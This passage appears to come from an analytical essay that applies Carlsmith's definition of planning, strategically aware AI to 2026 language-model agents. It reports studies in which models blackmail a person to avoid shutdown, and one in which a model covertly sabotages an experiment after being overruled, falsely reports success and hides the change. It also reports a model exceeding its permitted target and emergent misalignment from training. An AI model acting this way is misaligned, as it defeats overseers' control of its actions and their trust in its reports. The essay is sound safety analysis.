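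An agent might plan in only one of these three places. A model that never planned beyond the next word could still be part of an agent that drafts a fix, tests it and keeps it only if the tests pass. Since a planner can consist of parts that don't plan, planning in any of them could satisfy Carlsmith's definition.

### Inside the computation of a word

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning inside the network because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night". A model that planned would choose a rhyme, such as "light", before starting the second line, then write a line that leads to it. Without planning ahead, it would start a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the end, when there might be none that fits.

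In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme before it writes the line. They used attribution graphs, which map how features inside the network influence one another and the output. When they changed the selected rhyme inside the network, the model wrote a different line. For example, if the model had selected "light", replacing it with "bite" should change more than the last word, since few lines that lead up to one would make sense with the other.

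This is the same kind of evidence that researchers obtained by editing routes in the Sokoban network, and GPT-3's text could not provide it. The planned word helps determine what the model writes before it reaches that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared several language models and found planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to one model.

But a line of verse is only a few words long, and the model is planning only more text. Choosing a rhyme in advance doesn't require predicting what a reader, a bank or a computer will do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the network silently plans a whole software repair.

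A different kind of test measures how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this by how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from models released up to April 2026, that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and might reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra improved most clearly on puzzles and other tasks that require sequential steps, such as following a chain of references between entries.

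The estimate is rough. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems, and a test that a model nearly aces can't show where its limit is. A task that takes a person half an hour may also involve recall or arithmetic but no planning. Still, the result is relevant to Garfinkel's doubt about whether a network could fit enough sequential steps into one pass to plan much. By late 2026, one pass could fit enough steps for fairly long chains of reasoning, though nobody has shown that Astra uses them to compare possible actions.

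### In written reasoning

Many recent models write at length before they answer. Developers encourage this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and models trained this way do better when they can write for longer.

These models therefore pass Garfinkel's test of planning, which is whether a system can improve a decision by thinking for longer. In the software task, the model could consider five possible causes of the double charge instead of two before it opened any files. Written reasoning is also the easiest kind of planning to recognize, because it often contains predictions about each option's consequences.

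This is good evidence of planning only if the reasoning helps cause the action. Turpin and colleagues (2023), quoted in *What's the plan?*, found that models biased toward a wrong answer, for example by a hint in a multiple-choice question, often wrote explanations that rationalized that answer. *What's the plan?* adds that this also applies to newer reasoning models, citing Chen and colleagues (2025). In the shop example, a stray comment in the code might lead the model to blame the bank, and the model might then argue persuasively for that conclusion without mentioning the comment.

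*What's the plan?* counts such cases as evidence that models plan internally. If a model writes an argument to support an answer, the network must already have that answer when the argument begins, much as Haiku already has its rhyme. On this view, unfaithful reasoning makes it harder to monitor an agent by reading its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the agent has no plan. Still, agentic planning requires more than having an answer in advance. A model that repeats a hint and then defends it has not chosen the answer because of what the answer would bring about.

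How much a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer probably depends on how hard the task is. The reasoning might be an afterthought if the model could solve the problem without writing anything, but a model that fails whenever it can't write must rely at least partly on the writing, even if the writing leaves things out. Astra seems to start needing written reasoning around tasks that take people half an hour. An agent's stated reasons for a quick decision, such as which of two emails to send, therefore deserve more suspicion than the intermediate results in a long calculation. Unfortunately, many decisions that matter for safety are quick.

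### In the loop of tools, notes and retries

To see how far the whole loop can carry a task, the usual measure is the *time horizon* developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks and records how long they take. It then puts a model in a scaffold with tools, runs the agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

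p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent's chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks that take people 30 minutes or less.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. A GPT-5 agent, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

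In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and in May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

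The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

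Long tasks are relevant to planning because METR does not count a collection of short, separate tasks as a long one. A thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could share them out. A typical task of several hours is more like repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that does a week of such work has to keep to its purpose, record what it learns and change course when something fails. Carlsmith requires planners to execute their plans as well as make them, and completing such work is strong evidence of execution.

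Success on tasks where tests report every error immediately is weaker evidence of foresight, because an agent can get a long way by repeatedly fixing those errors without predicting much. Foresight matters more when feedback is slow or unclear, and agents do worse there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks require judgment about what is worth doing, so failure at them might reflect poor judgment as much as poor planning.

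Results from real workplaces also suggest that METR's horizons don't measure how far ahead agents can plan in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

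The loop also affects the argument between Carlsmith and Garfinkel about Ben-planning, in which thinking about a problem makes a system better at it afterward. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so the bare model doesn't improve in this way. But if the scaffold saves the note about refunds, the agent can skip the fix that failed when the owner asks for the same repair next month. The agent may therefore be a Ben-planner even though the model inside it is not.

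### Using knowledge of shutdown in a plan

Software repair shows little about strategic awareness, since an agent can usually fix a payment page without considering who could switch it off. Researchers have tested whether agents use that kind of knowledge when they plan by putting them in situations where it matters. The best-known example, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), placed models from several companies in fictional organizations where they faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with the organization's.

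In one scenario, an agent whose instructions give it a strong goal learns from emails that it is about to be decommissioned. The emails also contain compromising personal information about the person in charge of the shutdown. Some models used this information to blackmail that person. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 summary of later work on the problem, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and lethal harm.

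*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the kind of reasoning that often came with the blackmail. The agent states its main goal, observes that it could not serve that goal if it were decommissioned, concludes that it must prevent this, and decides that using the information is the most effective way to do so. The agent makes the kind of prediction about shutdown that Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness calls for, and it appears to choose an action because of that prediction.

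Critics object that such scenarios are contrived, because the agent finds a threat, a means of countering it and a deadline in the same inbox, which rarely happens in a real office. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree. They think Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chat without tools, left the model without guidance in this setting. On their account, the model then treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as its original training text would suggest, drawing on expectations about AI that probably came from science fiction.

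A related scenario about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called "Claude", although the rate was still quite high with its own name. An agent that resisted only because its goal was at stake would have the same reason to resist under any name. So the 96% can't be taken as the rate at which agents would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

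But a model that continues a story can still plan. To write a convincing scene in which an AI saves itself, the model has to work out how the AI could do that, and when the model runs as an agent, the next line of the story may be an email that the scaffold sends. Carlsmith's standard depends on whether planning predicts the agent's behavior, and it would here, at least while the scene lasted. However, the objective would belong to a character, and a change of name or tone might bring out another character with a different objective.

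In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in less dramatic settings. In one, an agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company and objects to an experiment, but the project leader has told it that the decision is final. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run the paper describes most fully, the model reasoned that canceling the experiment openly would alert its colleagues, who would probably just restart it. Instead, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a success, and admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

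This is better evidence that planning and strategic awareness can operate together. The agent had to work out the situation from old messages. It compared two options by predicting how people with authority over the project would respond to each, then took the one the comparison favored. It aimed to control one experiment and made no attempt to gain lasting power, but it based its plan partly on what it knew about how people could overrule it.

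Only one of the other 11 models interfered covertly, in a single run, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini and adjusting them, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that the suspicion affected its behavior. Because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted, Lynch and colleagues compare that reasoning with the alternatives the agent had and with what happened in similar runs.

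### What training changed

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its original test. That could mean that newer models no longer connect shutdown with their goals, or that they make the connection but reject what follows from it. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues on older models help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios.

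| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that reasoning data | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior alone did little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Training on examples in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma produced the same improvement as the largest set of scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text. The model only gives advice in these examples, so it could not have learned by copying the right action. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AI systems cut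 the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The advice-trained model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario still has the parts of a plan. The model lists five options, including blackmail. It works out that the purpose of blackmail would be to get the shutdown canceled, and notes that a colleague has already tried persuasion and failed and that it has no access to technical systems beyond email. It then accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders have made a legitimate decision. If the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model chose, training changed how it ranks its options but not its understanding of shutdown.

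That reading fits the breadth of the effect, since we would expect someone who learned better values from giving advice to apply them to their own decisions. But training may instead have strengthened a well-behaved character that the model plays, or taught it to write more about ethics, either of which would affect its choices less directly. The difference matters because a model can learn to avoid one kind of plan in one kind of scenario while its criteria elsewhere stay much the same. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

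OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similarly large change between two of the company's models. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is more capable and can finish much longer tasks, so it is unlikely that it stayed within the permitted target because it couldn't find a way around the obstacle.

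### How far the agents of late 2026 meet the definition

The best agents of late 2026 are agentic planners by Carlsmith's loose standard, at least on software and similar tasks. If you know an agent's task and the obstacle it has just met, you can usually predict what it will do next by asking what would get the task done. It doesn't matter here whether most of the planning happens inside the network, in the written reasoning or in the loop. The case is weaker for work with slow or ambiguous feedback, where agents perform worse and foresight is harder to distinguish from persistence.

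There is no longer much doubt that leading models have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires. They can explain what more computing power would let them do, or how a company would react if a program resisted shutdown, about as well as most people can. It is less certain that agents use this knowledge when they plan, but in simulations some have chosen between actions by predicting how people would respond to each. So some agents can meet the awareness clause in some circumstances.

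This evidence isn't enough to say how often language-model agents plan this way, because the simulations showed the agent facts about shutdown or oversight directly. An agent repairing a shop's website might never use its knowledge of power. A more informative experiment would leave such facts in the background of an ordinary job and vary how useful power was. If the agent's choices followed those differences across many settings, and under many names, it would be hard to explain them as the agent repeating a familiar story.

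## Which entity in a language-model system would be the APS system

Carlsmith attributes the three properties to "an AI system", but when a language model is deployed, several things could count as the system. Which one to choose hardly mattered for AlphaGo. A company that deploys a language model stores one set of weights and runs copies of it on many machines, which handle a huge number of conversations at once. In each conversation, the model writes as a character, usually a helpful assistant. A scaffold may give the model tools so that it can act as an agent, and many such agents may work together for an organization that also employs people.

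In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of these entities, if any, has a mind, and call this the individuation problem. Finding the APS system is a more modest task, because Carlsmith requires only that treating something as a planner helps to predict what it does. So the best candidate is the entity whose objectives and world model best predict the actions people worry about.

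| Candidate | The three properties | How long its objectives last | What would shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | None while idle, though they contain the skills and knowledge | It has none while idle | Deleting every copy |
| One conversation | Possibly all three, but without tools it can act only through its readers | Until the conversation ends or changes direction | Sending it no more text |
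| The character | Its own objectives, with the model's skills and knowledge | As long as training and context keep producing it | Retraining the model, or bringing out another character |
| Model plus scaffold | Possibly all three | As long as the task stays in its instructions or notes | Stopping the loop and canceling its access to tools |
| Group of instances | Possibly all three, even if no member has them all | As long as the members keep working toward a shared result | Stopping most members, or whatever coordinates them |
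| Organization with people | Possibly all three, but Carlsmith counts it as human | Often decades | Closing it down by law or by force |

### The weights and the machines

A language model's weights are a file of numbers. The file contains what the model has learned about payment software and being switched off, but it makes no predictions or choices until a computer runs it.

The philosopher David Chalmers doesn't think we talk to the model itself when we talk to a chatbot. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he gives three reasons: a model is an abstract object, it stays the same while a conversation changes, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The last reason matters most for identifying the APS system, because if the same model helps write a phishing email in one conversation and refuses in another, no single set of objectives predicts both. Goldstein and Lederman (2025)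 agree that beliefs and desires can't adequately predict the behavior of a model as a whole.

The hardware is no better a candidate. A company might process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each of those machines also works on other people's conversations. Switching off the Texas machine wouldn't stop an agent that could continue elsewhere, and it would interrupt unrelated agents.

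Even so, security staff should probably worry about the weights more than anything else on the list, because someone who steals them can start new agents anywhere, and stopping one agent does not affect the weights.

### One conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A thread can survive a change of machine, and even a change of model if the new model takes over the earlier conversation. These mechanics are what matter for finding an APS system, though the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on them and neglecting experience.

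The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation, because he thinks too little connects one step of the computation to the next besides the transcript and the unchanged weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it saves intermediate results and uses them to compute later tokens. To predict the 101st token, Meta's Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

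These links can carry something like an intention, such as the rhyme Claude chooses before it writes a line of verse. Suppose Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit", and a different model took over after the words "His hunger". The new model would have the same text but not the saved results, so it might end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model continued on another machine, it would rebuild almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript, including the plan to write "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model would be a different mind, and they prefer to identify the individual with one model's part in one conversation, which they call a virtual instance.

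Which view predicts better probably depends on where the plan is stored. An agent that has written "find out why customers pay twice, without breaking refunds" in its notes will probably keep pursuing that goal after the model is replaced, since the new model can read it. A plan that exists only in the saved results may disappear. Anyone who swaps models during a long task to disrupt a bad plan should therefore also check the notes.

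Shutdown can also be reversed. If a company stops a conversation but keeps the transcript, it can resume the conversation months later from nearly the same state. A planner that understood this might have less reason to resist a pause than to resist someone deleting the transcript.

### The character the model plays

A single conversation can contain more than one set of objectives. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, and *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and colleagues, describe a language model as able to play many characters. Beckmann and Butlin summarize the simulator view by saying that the same model might produce a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. On this view, the model is too unlike an agent to have objectives of its own, and each character is too short-lived to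 keep its objectives for long. A villain plotting to seize a kingdom could plan with strategic awareness, but he would have that goal only until the scene ended.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that further training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. On this account, people can sensibly attribute goals to the Assistant without attributing them to the network that produces it, just as readers attribute goals to Hamlet without attributing them to the page.

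Part of the evidence comes from training with unexpectedly broad effects. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as violent recommendations, to half of the test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Marks and colleagues suggest that a malicious character might slip security flaws into someone's program, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more malicious in general. This explanation also fits the finding that the broad misalignment doesn't appear when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since writing it is then only obedient.

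Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character is the only planner. They describe a range of possibilities:

- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the pursuit of goals belongs to the characters.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask.
- On the *router* view, a simple mechanism chooses between characters. A model trained to keep people chatting might search for whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters wants that.
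- On the *actor* view, another humanlike character plays the Assistant and may distort the part for its own purposes.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to choose between these. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the AI would answer a harmless question about dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the *user's* text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before its assistant training typically gave each about 50%. Something like the Assistant's preferences affected the result even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. Those preferences may have influenced how the model wrote the user's part, or the network may have preferences that don't belong to any character.

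Another result counts against the strongest shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the technical data of a programming notebook. We might expect a hidden agent with steady goals to leave more trace of them. But Marks and colleagues also point out that game-playing networks learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning without any characters to draw on. As companies do more reinforcement learning, the character may explain less of what their models do.

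The answer matters because developers put a lot of effort into the Assistant's values. If the Assistant is the only planner, giving it good values would do most of what is needed to make the whole system safe. If the network plans separately, developers could give the Assistant good values and the system could still act on the wrong objectives.

Beckmann and Butlin think characters have enough internal structure to be candidates in their own right. They tested the open model Qwen 3 32B in a conversation where it had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" each time. They then shifted the results saved from its earlier replies slightly toward the assistant character, without changing the text of the conversation. When they asked ten more times, it called itself a language model every time. This is preliminary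 evidence, from one model and one conversation, that the current character depends partly on the results saved from earlier replies.

They offer two ways to count characters. The first treats each stretch of a conversation with a stable character as a separate individual. The second counts the machinery in the model that produces the character, so the Assistant is the same individual wherever it appears. The obvious objection is that a person can survive a change of character. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his head, but people still regard him as one man. For finding an APS system, the change of character matters more than whether the individual survived it. Gage's colleagues had to revise what they expected of him, as would anyone who relies on an agent whose character has changed. Such a change could also end a dangerous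 objective without anybody switching off the agent.

### The model with its scaffold

A character in a chat window can persuade a shop's owner to change the payment page, but a language-model agent can change it directly. Carlsmith requires planners to execute their plans, and the agent's scaffold provides most of the means of doing so.

The scaffold also controls what information the model gets about its surroundings. *Position* (2025), a critique of treating language-model agents as normal agents, points out that the model receives text descriptions of things instead of sensing them, and that some information may be lost as a result. Ambiguous or hostile text can also change how the model represents its situation. If the scaffold truncates a long log and drops the line about refunds, even an excellent planner will base its plan on a false picture of the situation.

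The model plus its scaffold is usually the most useful unit to assess as a possible APS system. The same weights might lack advanced capability without tools but have it when given a laboratory's equipment and a large budget. The scaffold can also make objectives last longer, because it can store a goal and present it to a new conversation every morning for a year, even if no single conversation lasts more than an hour. To shut the agent down, its owner has to stop the scaffold's loop, cancel any scheduled restarts, and revoke any passwords the agent could still use.

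A drawback of this choice is that two agents with different scaffolds count as two systems even if they run the same weights and play the same character, so a list of agents may not show what they have in common.

### Planners made of parts that don't plan

The scaffold is ordinary software and doesn't plan, but the model inside it often does. A system can also plan when none of its components plans by itself, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows. It consists of four programs that together plan how to raise a company's earnings. Suppose the company wants a strategy for the next five years. One program proposes buying a supplier, and another predicts that this would raise earnings by 8%. A third predicts that a panel of human judges would find the purchase legal and ethical. A fourth divides the purchase into tasks, such as arranging a loan, and assigns them to other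 systems.

The world model here is mostly in the first program, which has to represent what control of a supplier would allow the company to do. The objective comes from combining the first program's earnings forecast with the third program's verdict. If an engineer replaced earnings with market share, the whole system's objective would change even though three of the four programs stayed the same. The second program only writes plans, which isn't enough to make it an agentic planner.

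Carlsmith stresses that nobody would create this planner by accident, since its designers want it to do a chief executive's job. But they might not want every plan it finds. If a campaign to weaken the industry's regulator scored well on earnings, and the third program wrongly predicted that the judges would approve, the suite would start to gain power in a way its designers didn't intend. Someone who inspected each of the four programs separately for a desire for power wouldn't find one.

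An arrangement like this also lets people intervene between steps. Human judges could replace the third program and read each plan before the fourth acted on it. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check, but expects pressure to remove it as the other parts become faster and people slow them down. He adds that human involvement may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole system, as when a judge has ten seconds to approve each 50-page plan.

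Eric Drexler made the best-known case for relying on service-like systems in 2019. A service does a particular job on request, such as translating a contract or designing a valve, and a company can combine many services without building one general agent that runs everything. Carlsmith cites Drexler on the value of specialized systems and accepts much of his argument. Engineers can optimize a specialized system more heavily for its job, which is why the best dedicated flashlight is better than the one on a phone. Specialization can also limit danger. A system that is excellent at one kind of research but bad at hacking and persuasion could be as useful for curing cancer as one that is good at all three.

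Carlsmith and Drexler disagree about how far specialized systems can replace general agents. Carlsmith says that many of Drexler's arguments against the usefulness of agents concern agents that improve themselves or pursue unbounded goals, neither of which his own definition requires. He adds that specialized systems can be hard to coordinate, much as it is easier to have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Once somebody coordinates them well, the combination may act like a general agent. Drexler disputes Carlsmith's expectation that competition will push people out of the process.

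Garfinkel, in his review for Open Philanthropy, was more inclined to treat very modular systems separately, and suggested that Carlsmith might define APS systems to exclude "a loose network of thousands of distinct ML models". If the danger came from how such a network fit together, he argued, institutional design would be a better guide to it than human psychology or evolution. The remedy might be to change how the parts interact instead of how developers train each one, and keeping people involved would be much more promising. He was generally more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking emerged from many parts than one in which individual systems displayed it, though he didn't hold this view firmly.

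Carlsmith shared the optimism. He also agreed that large composite agents can mislead people who think of them as enlarged humans. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behavior as if it were a very powerful person would often give the wrong answer. He still didn't want to exclude modular systems, for two reasons. Developers could end up with parts they can't interpret inside an institution they can't understand. And if they have to use machine learning even for basic cognitive tasks, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the parts. In his view, dividing a system into modules matters only if it makes the system easier to understand or control.

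The agents of 2026 support Carlsmith on the second point. Garfinkel's automated chief executive might be safer because its parts don't seek power and perhaps don't plan. Companies now often build large systems out of language-model agents that can each plan by themselves, so that reason doesn't apply to those systems.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. The group could therefore do in four days what one agent could not, so any advanced capability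 here belonged at least partly to the group.

Which entity planned depends on whether the goal in question is a single step of the proof or the whole theorem. An agent working on one step could plan toward finishing it, by predicting which estimate would fail and trying another, without needing any view of the whole proof. If a coordinating agent divided up the work and compared approaches, it planned toward the theorem. If the agents instead chose their own work from a shared list of results, perhaps no single agent planned toward the theorem.

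The group could be a planner even then. Suppose the most promising approach had failed after 40 hours. If you could have predicted that the agents would move to the next best approach, just from knowing that the goal was a proof, then the group did something close enough to planning for Carlsmith's purposes. But if thousands of them would have kept refining steps that were no longer useful, "the group" would be only a name for many separate planners.

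The proof gives no evidence that the group was strategically aware. The agents may all have known what extra chips would do for them, but a proof about fluids can't show whether they used that knowledge in their plans. The objective was also short-lived, because a group whose only objective was to prove the theorem would have had nothing left to do once it had a computer-checkable proof.

Stopping one agent would have reduced the group's labor by about a ten-thousandth, unless that agent was the coordinator. OpenAI could presumably have stopped them all, because it controlled the machines. Stopping them all would be far harder if the agents could restart one another and ran on computers with many different owners.

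The largest candidate is OpenAI itself, including its staff. Its goals outlast any project or model, and its plans would be more useful than the agents' own plans for predicting what 10,000 agents will be used for next. Carlsmith counts companies as human because people are central to them. His remark about human involvement in the chief executive's work suggests that a company would stop counting as human once its staff could no longer meaningfully change what it did, even if it still employed them.

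### Counting agents, failures and power

The Navier–Stokes project involved one agent if the right unit is the group or the Assistant, and about 10,000 if it is each running instance. The count affects how people should estimate risk, though not what happened.

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to seize power during a project. On average, one agent will try. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent tries is

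1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If the agents' failures are independent, trouble is likely but small. The chance that more than three agents misbehave is only about 2%, and thousands of others could notice and report them. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance of any trouble falls to 1 in 10,000, but all 10,000 agents would misbehave together, leaving none to report it. The average number of misbehaving agents is the same in both cases, so an estimate of how often a typical agent misbehaves can't distinguish them.

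Real failures will fall somewhere in between. A flaw from training affects every instance that shares the weights, as the experiment with insecure code suggests. A strange character that emerges in a long conversation affects only that conversation, unless the agent writes something into notes that other instances read. When failures are correlated, developers who find a fault in one copy know that the others have it too, and can correct it everywhere at once. But correlation is a serious weakness when one copy supervises another, because the supervisor may share the fault it is supposed to catch.

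Power gained by one instance helps another only if the two want compatible results. If an agent on the Navier–Stokes project had broken into a data center, the extra chips would have helped all the agents, provided they all wanted the theorem proved. An agent about to be shut down could then still have had a reason to acquire them. But if each agent wanted only to finish its own step, one that was about to stop would have had no use for the chips.

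On Goldstein and Lederman's account of what chatbots want, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, a running instance has general tendencies to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals its prompt supplies. Training gives every instance the same general tendencies, but different prompts can supply completely different goals. For example, two copies of one model might negotiate for a buyer and a seller, so a gain for one would be a loss for the other. But if training had also given both a wish to stay in operation, they would have something to cooperate on, whatever their clients wanted.

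Agents with different objectives might still work together against people, and Carlsmith notes that copies of one system may coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. His argument doesn't require the systems to form a single agent, because he adds up the power that all APS systems gain. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, even though no one person or institution rules the world.

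## Whether the definition presupposes coherent goals

Agentic planners make plans "in pursuit of objectives", which suggests that a settled set of aims guides everything the system does, as the aim of winning guides every move AlphaZero makes. Trained networks may not have such aims. Training could leave a network with thousands of separate tendencies, such as flattering one kind of user, finishing one kind of program or refusing one kind of request, that don't add up to any common aim. The system would then have little reason to gain power, because it would have no consistent aim for that power to serve later. Premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument also attribute power-seeking to problems with a system's objectives. If the systems have no real objectives, these premises explain their behavior by something that doesn't exist.

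Carlsmith's definition doesn't require objectives to be simple or constant, or planners to maximize utility, so it avoids the crudest version of this objection. But that helps only if the rest of the argument doesn't require these things either. The crucial step is Carlsmith's prediction that a planner with problematic objectives will, by default, seek power whenever it can see that power would serve those objectives.

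This prediction requires the system's aims to last as long as its plan does, but they can otherwise differ between situations or from one day to the next. An agent that copies its own files to an outside computer might need steady aims for a few minutes. One that builds up political influence would need them for years, or would need successors that shared them.

### The couch potato and the rockets

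In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel wrote that he felt nervous about relying on the concept of an objective. He thought the word "objectives" leads readers to imagine activist, single-minded agents with ambitions far beyond their own surroundings.

His counterexample was a couch potato who mostly stays home playing video games, runs errands, and occasionally sees friends or practices a skill. This person makes plans, such as considering a trip to the gym and deciding against it, and knows well enough what money and influence can do. The couch potato therefore has agentic planning and strategic awareness, but is hardly the sort of agent those terms bring to mind.

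Garfinkel thought that describing a system like this in terms of objectives makes it sound almost impossible to build. If every objective pushes as hard as it can, the designer has to make them all cancel out. He compared this to strapping thousands of extremely powerful rockets to an object without making it move very far, when one misplaced rocket would send it flying. But he didn't think real couch potatoes depend on such a delicate balance. He also didn't think they stay on the sofa because they lack intelligence, care only about the next few minutes or can't consider certain plans. And he didn't find it natural to say that they would start grabbing power if someone changed their objectives slightly.

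Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but thought we can describe such a person well in terms of objectives. They want snacks, good movies and no hassle, and they act accordingly. They would also do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so their lack of interest in power depends partly on how much effort power would take. His main reply was that developers will want a system that is as unthreatening as an ordinary couch potato but outperforms people at work like science, hacking and persuasion. He thought that with this "superintelligent couch potato", we do have to ask what happens when a system pursues its objectives with extreme ability.

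This reply assumes there is a fact about what a couch potato would do with vastly greater abilities. Elsewhere in his report, Carlsmith doubts that such facts generally exist. He is skeptical that there is a single "omnipotent Joe", or a single omnipotent version of MuZero, the Coca-Cola company or his mother's dog. He suggests asking instead how a *particular* way of improving a system would change its behavior.

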